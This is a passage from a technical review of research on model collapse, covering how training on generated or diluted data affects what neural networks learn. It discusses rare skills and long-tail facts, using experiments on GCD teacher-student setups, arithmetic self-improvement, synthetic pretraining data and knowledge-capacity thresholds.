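Generated data was better at first. Dohmatob and colleagues compared the students after 30, 60 and 90 million examples in each of the six bases. In these 18 comparisons, students trained on generated data led in ten and tied in eight. The researchers suggest that the teachers' answers simplify the hard cases, which gives the students a clearer signal. In base 4913, for example, a teacher that can't recognise multiples of 7 answers 1 for a pair with a GCD of 7. For a student that can't recognise them either, this answer is easier to predict than the correct one.

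After 300 million examples, students trained on clean data and students trained on generated data were within three GCDs of each other in every base, so stopping there would have shown almost no harm from generated data. After a billion examples, every student trained on generated data had learned exactly as many GCDs as its teacher, while those trained on clean data had learned more. The gap ranged from 2 GCDs in base 420 to 18 in base 10.

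In a figure in the workshop version of the paper, Dohmatob and colleagues show which skills one base-4913 student of each kind learned over about 1.8 billion examples. Both learned the groups of GCDs that depend on 2, 3, 4 and 5, but only the student with clean data went on to learn those that depend on 7, 8, 9 and 11. The frequency formula implies that these four groups would raise accuracy on random pairs only from about 93% to 97%, so average accuracy again hides much of the difference.

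That figure includes only one run of each kind, so it can't show how much the timing varies between seeds. The evidence for the general pattern is better, because the researchers trained ten students on each kind of data in bases 1000, 2023 and 4913. The test loss kept falling with clean data and levelled off with generated data.

### A ceiling, not a loss

No network lost anything it had learned, although Dohmatob and colleagues describe the result as the "un-learning" of skills. The students trained on generated data never ended up worse than their teachers, so the experiment, which covers only one generation, offers no evidence that skills decline from one generation to the next.

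The students stopped at their teachers' level, which is not very surprising. A teacher's answers follow a fixed rule, and a student that copies the rule perfectly will have the same gaps. To do better, a student would have to give answers that contradict its training data. Networks trained on clean data kept improving well beyond that level, which is more informative because it shows that neither the design of the network nor the length of training was the obstacle.

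The experiment also differs from the theory it was meant to test, in which rare items are absent from the generated data. In the experiment, wrong answers replaced the rare ones. The researchers still sampled the pairs uniformly, so a pair with a GCD of 7 came up as often as in clean data, but in base 4913 the teacher gave the answer as 1. A closer test of the theory would have left out the pairs that the teacher got wrong. A student might then have done better, since it wouldn't have been trained on wrong answers, or it might still have failed for lack of examples.

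### Mixing correct and generated answers

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained students on mixtures, with ten runs for each mixture in three of the bases. They counted a run as successful if it learned at least one GCD that a student trained only on generated data could not. The delay is the number of examples, in millions, between learning this GCD and learning the one before it.

| Generated share | Successes out of 10, base 1000 | Base 2023 | Base 4913 | Delay, base 1000 | Base 2023 | Base 4913 |
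|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 7 | 10 | 243 | 567 | 520 |
| 9% | 8 | 8 | 9 | 320 | 530 | 340 |
| 27% | 5 | 7 | 10 | 560 | 1,220 | 680 |
| 50% | 2 | 7 | 8 | 190 | 1,220 | 1,180 |
| 73% | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |

Across the three bases, the number of successes out of 30 fell from 27 with clean data to 25, 22, 17 and then 0 as the share of generated data rose. Most of the decline up to a 50% share came from base 1000. In base 2023, the mixtures did as well as clean data until the generated share reached 73%.

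The delays are weaker evidence. The researchers conclude that the plateau gets longer as the generated share rises, as their theory predicts, but the delays don't rise steadily. In base 4913 the delay was shorter with 9% generated data than with none, and the 190 million in base 1000 comes from only two successful runs. In base 2023 with 27% generated data, the reported delay since the previous GCD is 1,220 million examples, but according to the paper's table the new GCD appeared after 790 million examples in total. The delay can't be longer than the total, so the two figures may be different kinds of average.

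Dohmatob and colleagues stopped most runs at about 3 billion examples to limit computation. They suggest that many unsuccessful runs were still on the plateau and would have succeeded later. That is plausible for some mixtures, but it doesn't fit the results at 73% generated data well. In 3 billion examples of that mixture, a student sees about 810 million correct answers. With clean data alone, half of the base-1000 students had succeeded by 465 million examples. If the generated answers had merely been useless, at least about half of the runs at 73% should have succeeded, but none did.

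A likelier reason is that most of the answers for the missing GCDs were wrong, which more data of the same kind can't fix. With 73% generated data in base 4913, the answer given for pairs with a GCD of 7 is 7 in 27% of cases and 1 in the rest, so a student that learned the mixture perfectly would still answer 1. With 27% generated data, most of the answers are right, and with 50%, half of them are.

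If this is correct, a student at 73% might have learned to recognise multiples of 7 without being counted as a success. The count depends only on the most probable answer, so it would not reflect a rise in the probability of the right answer from almost zero to 27%. A little further training on clean data might then reveal the skill. The published counts can't show whether this happened.

### Wrong answers compared with missing ones

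Other experiments, on addition, come closer to separating the effect of wrong answers from that of missing ones. They also show that a network can outperform its teacher if something other than the teacher checks or assembles the answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023), a language model with 582 million parameters learned to add numbers of up to 6 digits, then trained on its own answers to longer sums and reached 29 digits with at least 98% accuracy. Without checks that the answers were consistent with one another, errors built up and performance collapsed within a few rounds of training.

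*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) also links the accuracy of the answers generated in one round to performance on longer sums in the next. Many of the wrong answers had too few digits. A majority vote among several independently trained networks made the answers more reliable.

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, built long sums out of short ones. If a network can add 11 + 22 and 33 + 44, writing its answers side by side gives 3377, the answer to 1133 + 2244. The method fails when the right-hand sum carries into the left. For 1160 + 2245, it gives 33105 instead of 3405.

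When Shin and colleagues left these wrong answers in the training data, the network improved at first and then got worse. When they removed every sum with a carry between the two halves, it kept improving each round, up to sums of about 23 digits. It could also do test sums with such a carry, although the newly built data contained none. In this case, wrong examples of a kind of sum did more damage than having none.

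The network probably coped because the filtered data still contained carries inside each half, and it could apply the same operation at the boundary. The training data gave no similar help in another task, which was to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The network again learned from answers to shorter strings. Joining 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six ones, but combining the two separate answers gives only four, because a combined answer cannot exceed the longest run in either part. When the true run was three symbols longer than that limit, accuracy was close to zero, whether or not the researchers had filtered out the wrong answers.

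## Language models trained on generated text

In the GCD experiment, researchers could list the skills and check which ones each network had. Nobody has such a list for ordinary language, so most studies of language models trained on generated text measure something else. Many report the average loss or perplexity on human-written text, but these averages can hide the disappearance of nearly every rare skill. Others count how many different words or phrases remain in the generated text. This is closer to measuring skills, because a model may lose some knowledge when a word disappears from its training data, but it doesn't test what the model can do, and few studies include a test that does.

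### Replacing the data in every generation

Shumailov and colleagues made the term "model collapse" widely known with experiments in which each model learned from the output of the one before. Their language experiments used OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on the articles, generated new text with it, then fine-tuned a model on that text and repeated the process.

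The average damage was moderate. In the 2023 preprint of the work, perplexity on human-written text rose at first, then fell and settled between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's, which adds between 0.12 and 0.41 to the average loss. Later models tended to produce text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, plus some that it would never have produced. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results. None of this shows which skills the models lost, if any.

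*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) repeated the experiment with different shares of fresh human text in each generation. Every model started from the same pretrained weights and trained on 4,000 blocks of 64 tokens. Le also counted how many rare words, those outside the 1,000 most common, remained in the training text. The table shows the averages of five runs after ten generations. The first model's perplexity was 47.

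| Fresh human text | Perplexity on human text | Rare words kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 102 | 59% |
| 10% | 68 | 69% |
| 30% | 56 | 81% |
| 50% | 52 | 89% |

Without fresh text, the models kept more than the 33% of rare words that would have survived if each generation had been a random sample of the words in the previous one. Le suggests that the extra words came from the pretrained weights, since every generation started from them. Models trained from scratch in each generation would not have this source. Le also trained trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it and have no pretraining. On Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, they kept only 20% of the rare words after 12 generations, as expected from random sampling.

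Le summarises the process in a formula. Let q be the share of items, such as words or facts, that the current model has. Fresh data supplies any given item with probability φ, copying preserves an item with probability σ, and the item changes in the real world with probability u. The next model's share is then

φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u) × q,

and over many generations the share settles at φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)). Suppose fresh data supplies 15% of the rare items and copying preserves 90%. If nothing changes in the world, the models end up with 64% of the items, far more than the fresh data alone would give them. If a tenth of the facts change in each generation, they end up with 48%.

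In another experiment, Le trained OPT-125m on 2,000 invented facts and changed some of them between generations. This did test a skill, though only factual recall. The faster the facts changed, the less accurate the models were and the more often they gave outdated answers. For the less common facts, the formula's predictions were within 3 percentage points of the results on average. Models that inherited their predecessor's weights recalled more when the facts stayed the same, but gave more outdated answers when the facts changed.

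Dohmatob and colleagues tested repeated replacement on a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They divided a bigger collection of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-103, into about 2.2 million sequences of 128 tokens. The model received the first 96 tokens of each sequence and generated the last 32, using top-p sampling at 0.9 and a temperature of 0.9. The next model trained only on these generated tokens, and the researchers measured its loss on the human-written originals. The first round of generated data was still useful, though less so than the original, and the second was much worse.

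When 2% of the data was original, the damage was much smaller. The loss reached a plateau and then began to fall again, roughly as the theory of mixing predicts. But three quarters of every sequence was still human-written, so even rare subjects kept appearing in the prompts. The researchers also chose sampling settings that removed unlikely tokens, which would have made the decline steeper. And since they measured only loss, the recovery doesn't show that any particular ability came back.

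### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data and added each new batch of generated text to it. The error then stayed within a limit instead of growing with each generation. If every batch is as large as the original dataset, the share of original data falls to a half after one round and a tenth after nine, but the amount stays the same.

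A model can still get somewhat worse even when its error is limited. In the trigram experiments, Le kept every earlier dataset, so all the rare words from the first one remained. Perplexity on human text still rose by 30% for Darwin's book and 40% for *Moby-Dick*.

Keeping everything also gives each model more data to train on than the last. A developer with a fixed budget has to train on a sample instead. According to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, the loss seems to stabilise in this case too, although nobody had proved that it must. Rare content is more likely to be lost. If there are ten equal batches and the developer can train on only one batch's worth of data, a given page of the original data has a 10% chance of being in the sample. If it is left out and no generated text repeats what was on that page, the model will probably never see that content, though a later model still might.

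### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

Some of the disagreement about these results is about words. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues went through 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse:

- a catastrophic rise in average error
- any rise in average error compared with training on real data alone
- an average error that grows without limit over the generations
- variety that shrinks towards zero
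- a change in the scaling law
- the disappearance or blurring together of whole categories of content
- the disappearance of rare content
- the appearance of content that the real data would never contain.

Two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues trained image generators on a growing mixture of real and generated faces. The error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad's group called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw it as evidence that collapse had been avoided, since the error had stopped rising.

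Definitions can also shift within a single paper. Shumailov and colleagues defined early collapse as the loss of rare content, but one of their proofs concerns error that grows without limit. In the proof, each model estimates the mean and variance of a bell curve from n samples, then generates n samples for the next model. Every estimate of the mean is slightly off, and the errors add up, so after t rounds the expected squared error in the mean is tσ²/n, where σ² is the original variance. With 100 samples per round and a variance of 1, this error reaches 1 after 100 rounds. The tails of the curve also vanish, but the unlimited growth comes from the drifting mean.

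Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues think the popular fear that future models will become useless is unrealistic. In the most dramatic experiments, researchers throw away all earlier data after each generation of models, while real developers keep it, collect more and get better at filtering it. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore don't expect average error to rise catastrophically or without limit, but they expect some rare content to disappear. They say it is unclear how much will be lost or how fast.

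They also estimate how long a model that only counts frequencies would take to collapse completely, so that only one kind of item remains. The number of generations is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the data, a measure of its variety. With as much text as the web contains, developers could train trillions of models before noticing this collapse, but rare skills disappear much sooner.

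Jarvis, Klein and colleagues reply in another paper called *Position*, a 2026 paper on communities with little text online. They agree that the definitions conflict and that discarding all earlier data is unrealistic. But they worry that models will become narrow, handling common patterns well and rare ones badly, even if their output never turns into gibberish. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues expect something similar, so the two groups disagree mainly about how much the loss of rare content matters.

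Le questions the assumption that fresh human text will always be available. People who ask a model instead of researching a topic themselves may also stop writing about it. An archive of old text preserves old knowledge but can't supply facts that have changed since. Researchers also define model collapse differently. Wu and colleagues, for example, count a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data.

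### Rephrased web pages and generated textbooks

The largest controlled comparison of clean and generated data, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, covers a single generation. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens of data. The clean data was unfiltered web text. A model with 7 billion parameters generated three other kinds of data: web pages rewritten in clear, encyclopedia-like English; web pages rewritten as questions and answers; and new textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages.

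Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on web text. But a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone on large data budgets. The best share of rephrased text was usually around 30%.

Training on textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss than training on web text. A mixture with one third textbooks did better than web text after about 20 billion tokens, while a mixture with two thirds remained worse. For small models and datasets, the best share of textbooks was often below 5%.

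Using a larger model to rephrase pages did not always produce better training data. The version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters produced better data than the one with 3 billion, but the version with 70 billion did no better than the 8-billion version and was consistently worse for encyclopedia-like text.

Kang and colleagues also estimated the loss each kind of data would reach with unlimited parameters and tokens. Every mixture had a lower estimated loss than web text alone, which they see as evidence against the idea that any generated data must eventually do harm. But generated textbooks alone also had a lower estimated loss than web text, despite doing much worse in the actual training runs, so these estimates deserve little weight.

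The runs show that a substantial share of generated text can improve average loss at this scale. One reason may be that the web text was unfiltered. Rewriting a messy page also cleans it, so better filtering of the original pages might have achieved some of the same improvement.

The study provides little evidence about skills, because the researchers measured only loss, on 14 kinds of English text and a set of Wikipedia articles. They left out code and mathematics, and they list the lack of benchmark tests as a limitation. They found that generated text covered a slightly narrower range of words than web text. Words that were common in the test data but rare or absent in the training data, such as the Danish "hvor" and the Turkish "dön", had a high loss. None of the training sets, including the web text, covered everything.

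### Strong skills and weak skills

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, tried to measure individual skills. They fine-tuned models that could already follow instructions on problems the models had written themselves. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct seemed to improve at skills it was already good at, such as questions about money, and to get worse at weaker ones, such as algebra and scheduling. Luo and colleagues call this a polarization of competence.

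To estimate the skills, they had a language model label each question with the skills it requires. They then applied DINA, a method from educational testing that treats each skill as something a test-taker either has or lacks. A model with all the skills for a question should answer it correctly 90% of the time, and a model that lacks even one should do so only 10% of the time. The method uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to calculate the probability that the model has each skill.

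This calculation can exaggerate small differences. Suppose ten questions all depend on one skill, and the model starts with a 50% probability of having it. Each right answer multiplies the odds that it has the skill by nine, and each wrong answer divides them by nine. The estimated probability is then 50% with five right answers, 99% with six and 1% with four. A difference of one question can therefore look like gaining or losing a whole skill, much as exact-match scoring can make gradual progress look like a jump.

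The changes in test scores were small. Luo and colleagues ran five rounds, adding 500 generated problems each time and keeping the human-written ones. In each round they trained from the same initial model. The table gives Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, and its average accuracy across GSM8K and three harder tests, for several sources of training data.

| Training data | GSM8K | Average of four tests |
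|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 78.32% | 43.45% |
| Human-written problems | 79.98% | 44.55% |
| Human-written, plus problems imitating examples | 77.97% | 43.66% |
| Human-written, plus problems from KITE | 81.12% | 45.23% |

The apparent polarization came from problems that imitated examples. On GSM8K, these problems cancelled out the benefit of the human-written ones, but they left the model's score only 0.35 percentage points below where it started, a difference of about five questions out of 1,319.

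The researchers developed KITE to avoid this. It prompts for new problems about the skills that seem weakest and makes less likely wording more common. The model then answers each problem ten times, and KITE favours problems on which the plausible answers disagree moderately. Targeting weak skills mattered most. Without it, the average fell from 45.2% to 43.2%, slightly below the initial model's.

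KITE also had the best average for the other four models, though it usually led the next best method by less than a point. Luo and colleagues did not estimate the individual skills again after using KITE, so it isn't clear that the gains came from the weak ones. They describe their skill estimates as a heuristic, not a calibrated measurement. They also did not check how common each skill was in the training data. A skill can be weak without being rare, since a common type of problem can be difficult.

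### Better scores with less recall

A model can lose the ability to recite its training data while its benchmark scores improve. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models write text without any prompt, then fine-tuned them on it. To test how much of the original training data two Pythia models could still recite, they gave each model the first 50 tokens of 30,000 passages of prose and 10,000 passages of code, and counted how often it reproduced the continuation exactly. The table shows the approximate results at the higher of two learning rates, which changes the parameters more at each step.

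| Parameters | Material | Recited before | Recited after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Prose | 184 | about 5 |
| 1 billion | Code | 1,900 | 950 |
| 6.9 billion | Prose | 540 | 34 |
| 6.9 billion | Code | 2,660 | 1,390 |

The drop of over 95% reported in the abstract thus applies to prose in the smaller model. The larger model forgot roughly 94% of the prose, and both models forgot only around half of the code. The larger model gained about 2.5 points on the ARC-Challenge science test and 1.5 on the HellaSwag test of everyday reasoning, while the smaller model's scores rose briefly and then declined. At the lower learning rate, the smaller model improved slightly and forgot a moderate amount, while the larger one barely changed.

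The loss of memorized passages is direct evidence that further training on generated text can make an existing model lose specific content while its average scores rise. Reciting passages is a narrow ability, though, and often an unwelcome one, since the text may be private or under copyright. The four benchmarks would not detect a loss of rare facts. The models also gave the correct continuations a lower probability, so the loss was not just a change in which token ranked first, but a little retraining might still bring the passages back. The Pythia runs compared model sizes and learning rates, not kinds of text, so it is unclear whether 40 passes over a similar amount of human text would have erased as much.

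The effect on other skills depended on the model. The smallest Qwen2.5 model improved at reasoning and code after training on its own text, though some of its gains in mathematics soon faded. Llama-3.2-1B did not improve at mathematics and became much worse at writing code. Its coding also declined when it was trained on ordinary human text.

The Qwen model learned most from its own output, somewhat less from that of a larger model in the same family, and least from Llama's. The average loss of the generated text under the Qwen model did not explain these differences. Two sets of text with nearly the same loss, 9.10 and 9.01 per token, had opposite effects on reasoning. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that generated text mostly strengthens abilities a model already has and works best when it comes from a similar model. Training on such text might help with a dormant skill, but it would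 not teach the model a skill it lacks.

### Checking and filtering generated text

If wrong answers are the problem, developers can try to remove them. According to Luo and colleagues, Feng and colleagues showed that selecting generated data with a verifier can prevent collapse. Amin and colleagues found that even weak data can support further improvement if properly curated. To reduce the damage, Drayson and colleagues used software that detects machine-written text. Checking isn't always necessary, though. Alemohammad and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which a model got better at programming after training on its own unchecked solutions.

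A verifier removes wrong answers without adding missing questions, and it can make rare skills rarer. Suppose 1% of the generated problems need a rare skill, and the generator solves 5% of these and 95% of the others. After a perfect verifier discards every wrong solution, only about 0.05% of the remaining problems need the rare skill, making it about 19 times rarer. The correctness of the remaining examples may matter more than this loss, since wrong answers did more harm than missing ones in the arithmetic experiments. But a developer would have to generate many more problems that need the rare skill to make up for the shortage.

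Luo and colleagues' results also suggest that correct answers are not enough. They used the same external model to check and correct the answers to all the generated problems they compared. Problems that imitated examples still gave worse results than human-written problems alone, and only the choice of problems could explain why KITE did better.

Filtering generated text for plausibility can be harmful. In one of Le's trigram experiments, the models trained on a selected part of the generated text. When the selection was random, 20% of the rare words in Darwin's book survived 12 generations. When the filter favoured text that seemed likely based on other sentences from the book, only 2% survived. A filter that favoured rare words kept 56%, but it made the models worse at predicting human text, with perplexity rising twelvefold instead of eightfold.

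Another option is to edit human text instead of generating new text. Zhu and colleagues replaced individual tokens and proved that the error stays within a limit. Their proof assumes that the number of edits shrinks by at least a fixed proportion in each generation. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues point out that the number of edits fell only slightly in Zhu and colleagues' own experiment with GPT-2. If it shrank as fast as the proof assumes, most of the data would remain human-written.

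### Generated text in leading models

Developers already train models on generated text on purpose. Microsoft's Phi models were early examples, with textbook-style text in their pretraining data. According to Kang and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi-4 report describes this text as improving reasoning in long training runs, where more web text helps less. Microsoft also acknowledges weaker factual grounding and a greater risk of invented facts. Meta trained Llama 4 on generated reasoning data in an added stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues say that developers use generated data more for small models and particular stages of training than throughout the pretraining of the largest models.

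Generated text also reaches models unintentionally. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that it made up about 30% of the internet in 2025.

Models have still continued to improve, as Ivanov's study of open models and OpenAI's loss record both show. This is good evidence against the idea that generated text on the web must soon make new models worse overall. It doesn't refute the mathematical results on repeated replacement, because developers don't train models under the conditions those results assume. They keep their archives of human text, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues knew of no leading model that had started from its predecessor's weights.

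Models can improve on average and still lose rare skills, however. A developer may change the model's size, the amount of data, the filters and the later training at once, and any of these changes could outweigh the harm from generated text. Benchmarks also tend to cover skills that many people care about, which are seldom the rarest. Detecting a loss would require testing successive models on many rare skills, and tracing it to generated text would require a matching model trained without that text. Many facts appear only rarely in training data, so one might expect a trade-off like Phi-4's better reasoning and weaker factual grounding, but that result doesn't come from a comparison with a matching model.

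### Languages with little text

Jarvis and colleagues argue that languages and communities with little text online will lose the most. Text from these groups is already in the tail of the training data, and less generated text is needed to outnumber it. Adding 10,000 generated pages to a language with 10,000 human-written pages online would cut the human share to half, while adding them to English would make no noticeable difference.

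Filtering out generated text could make the data less representative, because detectors may misclassify unusual spelling, dialect or mixed languages as machine writing and remove authentic examples. Buying more human text is expensive. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that paying people for the text in a training set would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. Communities that can't afford human text may turn to generated text, which could make their data even less representative.

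They illustrate the need for extra data with the regression theory from *Strong Model Collapse*. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 10 times as much data if all of it is clean, but 100 times as much if 10% is generated. The second figure depends heavily on how wrong the generated data is. In the theory's formula, it corresponds to a c² of 0.9, where c² is the average squared difference between the generated and correct answers. About 11 times as much data is enough if c² is 0.1, but no amount is enough if c² is 1 or more.

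The case for this unequal harm rests mostly on reasoning about how training works. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that the real situation may be better than small experiments and theory suggest. Kang and colleagues' study shows high loss on Danish and Turkish words when the training data lacks those languages' vocabulary, but web text also had gaps, so generated text was not the only cause. Models also transfer knowledge between languages, which could protect a small language that shares enough with a large one. However, Jarvis and colleagues warn that repeated training may erode the small language's share of that common knowledge first.

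## Language models trained with chosen data thinned out, removed or replaced by junk

Generated text lacks rare content, contains more errors and is more uniform in style than human writing, so when training on it harms a model, researchers can rarely tell which difference is responsible. Other researchers keep most of the training text human-written and delete, dilute or replace a chosen part of it. If the model then fails to learn a skill, they know which part of the data was changed.

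### Facts and the documents that contain them

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the documents in a model's training data that could have taught it the answer to a question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these were the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The study covered two large sets of factual questions and two families of public models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, with 125 million to 176 billion parameters.

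Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant training documents. On the TriviaQA quiz, the largest BLOOM model answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents were relevant and more than 55% when about 10,000 were, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase. If the same relation held for thinned-out data, losing half the documents about every fact would lower accuracy by about 3 points, and losing nine tenths would lower it by about 10.

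These counts are rough. Of the 300 documents the researchers read, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Still, it mattered that both names appeared in the same document. Among questions with fewer than five such documents, accuracy was unrelated to the number of documents that mentioned only one of the names.

Two checks suggest that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. People who could see the necessary background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and so did GPT-Neo models when the researchers put a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer into the prompt. The models could evidently use text about rare subjects but lacked the facts themselves.

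To test for cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of English web pages. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band (1 to 10 relevant documents, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted all of those documents and trained a second model of the same design on the rest. Accuracy fell considerably on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions with few, because the first model had rarely answered those correctly.

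Common names appear in many documents, so the deletions removed about 30% of C4. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. The researchers compared the two models only on questions whose documents they had deleted, so some of the drop in accuracy may be due to the second model being worse in general. Comparing them on questions whose documents remained would have shown how much. The experiment also removed every relevant document, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes when only some are removed.

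Larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly, but the improvement was slow. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Extending that line, the researchers estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people, over five million times as many as the largest one has. Collecting more web pages may not help much either, since different collections are short of the same facts. The rank correlations between document counts in five collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

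### A threshold in the share of training data

An average over thousands of questions can rise smoothly even if a model learns each fact abruptly. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) therefore used equally common facts in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They invented hundreds of thousands of people, gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, and wrote short biographies from templates. They mixed the biographies with ordinary web text and trained models with the Pythia architecture from scratch. They counted a fact as learned if the model could complete a sentence about it exactly.

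The table shows results for a model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 biographies. Recall is the average across three seeds.

| Biographies' share of the data | Approximate appearances of each biography | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 200 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 250 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 300 | 7.3% |
| 35% | 350 | 27.5% |
| 40% | 400 | 40.4% |
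| 45% | 450 | 58.1% |

When a model with 410 million parameters was trained on four times as many biographies, its recall stayed near zero up to a share of 30%, then reached 80% at a share of 40%. Model size had a similar effect. When the researchers fixed the share and trained models of increasing size, recall stayed near zero up to some size and then quickly rose above 60%. With a larger share, smaller models could learn the biographies.

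Exact-match scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the loss on the biographies changed abruptly too. Results from the three seeds differed by only a few percentage points, whereas in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with data mixes, individual runs near the threshold either succeeded or failed. Recall here is an average over more than a million facts, which may reduce random differences between runs.

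In the table, a larger share also means more repetitions, so either could explain the differences in recall. To separate them, Gu and colleagues kept the share at 20% and trained the small model until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. It still recalled almost nothing, even with more than six times as many repetitions as the model in the last row. Extra training did help at larger shares. Halving the share from 80% to 40% roughly doubled the number of steps needed to reach a given level of recall, but as the share fell below 40%, that number grew at least exponentially.

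### Limited capacity

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing training to packing a knapsack with the most valuable items that fit. Suppose that a model has a limited capacity M and that the reducible part of its loss on web text is proportional to M^(−α). An extra unit of capacity then lowers this loss by an amount proportional to M^(−(α+1)), which shrinks as the model grows. A unit spent on biographies brings a fixed benefit that depends on how often each fact comes up. In a small model, web text offers the better return on every unit, so the lowest average loss comes from learning no biographies at all. Biographies become worth storing only when

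frequency of each fact > constant × M^(−(α+1)).

Beyond this point, all additional capacity goes to the biographies until the model has stored every one. The theory therefore implies a sharp bend followed by a steep climb, and the table shows both.

The quantization model leads to the same formula, with parameters in place of capacity, but Michaud and colleagues assumed that a fixed number of examples is enough to learn any skill. Here, thousands of examples were not enough when other material was a better use of the model's capacity.

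To check the formula, Gu and colleagues gave 10,000 biographies different frequencies and found the lowest frequency at which models of each size could learn them. They had predicted an exponent of 1.283 from their fit to the loss on web text, and they measured 1.152. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts 14 times rarer. In the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models had also learned facts about less popular subjects. This relationship roughly followed a power law, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views.

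This is much more optimistic than the estimate of 10^18 parameters. A likely reason is that the formula assumes thorough training, whereas the models in the earlier study made few passes over their data. A fact in 50 documents may have come up only about 50 times in training, too few for even a large model to learn it well.

Under this theory, removing some rare facts from the training data can help a model learn others. The 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing from the full set of 1.28 million biographies. Gu and colleagues then discarded 44% of the biographies but kept their overall share of the training data the same, so each remaining one appeared more often. Recall rose to about 40%. When they discarded only 37.5%, recall was near zero, which shows that small changes in the data can have a large effect on a model near the threshold.

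In another experiment, the researchers tested a calculation instead of facts. They took a collection of mathematical web pages and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. Models trained on a mixture of this collection and web text again showed thresholds, both in model size and in the collection's share of the mixture.

A specialised source would normally make up much less than 20% to 40% of the training text. But the biographies covered so many people that, at a share of 30%, each one made up only about a millionth of the text. Facts in real collections also vary in frequency and difficulty, so Gu and colleagues expect thresholds to be less visible there, even if each fact has one. That would fit the smooth curve for TriviaQA.

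### Junk that crowds out facts

Junk can do harm even when every useful fact appears as often as before. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, also trained models on invented biographies, but measured how many bits of knowledge the models stored per parameter. Without junk, models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

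They then made seven eighths of the training data junk, and trained for longer so that each useful fact still appeared at least 100 times. In the main test, the junk was biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or not at all, so the models could learn almost nothing about them. The table compares the useful knowledge these models stored with what models stored when they saw each fact 100 times without junk.

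| Junk | Appearances of each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% |
| 100 million people | 100 | as little as 5% |
| 100 million people | 300 | 33% |
| 100 million people | 600 | 67% |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 77% |
| 100 million people, useful text marked | 100 | 50% |
| 100 million people, useful text marked | 300 | 100% |
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | 100% |

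Ten times as much training did not fully make up for the junk. Putting a special token at the start of each useful passage was much more effective, and the models learned without further help that passages with the token were worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers could get a similar benefit by putting the name of the source website, such as wikipedia.org, before each document.

Junk consisting of the same 1,000 biographies repeated over and over did no harm, presumably because a model soon learns them and then has little left to learn from them. If this carries over to real text, a large amount of repetitive filler would do less damage than a constant supply of new but useless details.

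Longer training recovered most of the knowledge here, but it recovered hardly any below the threshold in Gu and colleagues' experiment. The difference may come from the kind of competing text. A model can always use more capacity to predict web text better, but it has nothing lasting to learn about people who appear only once.

### Rare items and learning from the prompt

Rare material also matters for in-context learning, although the skill doesn't depend on any particular rare item. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence had eight characters with number labels, then a ninth whose label the network had to predict.

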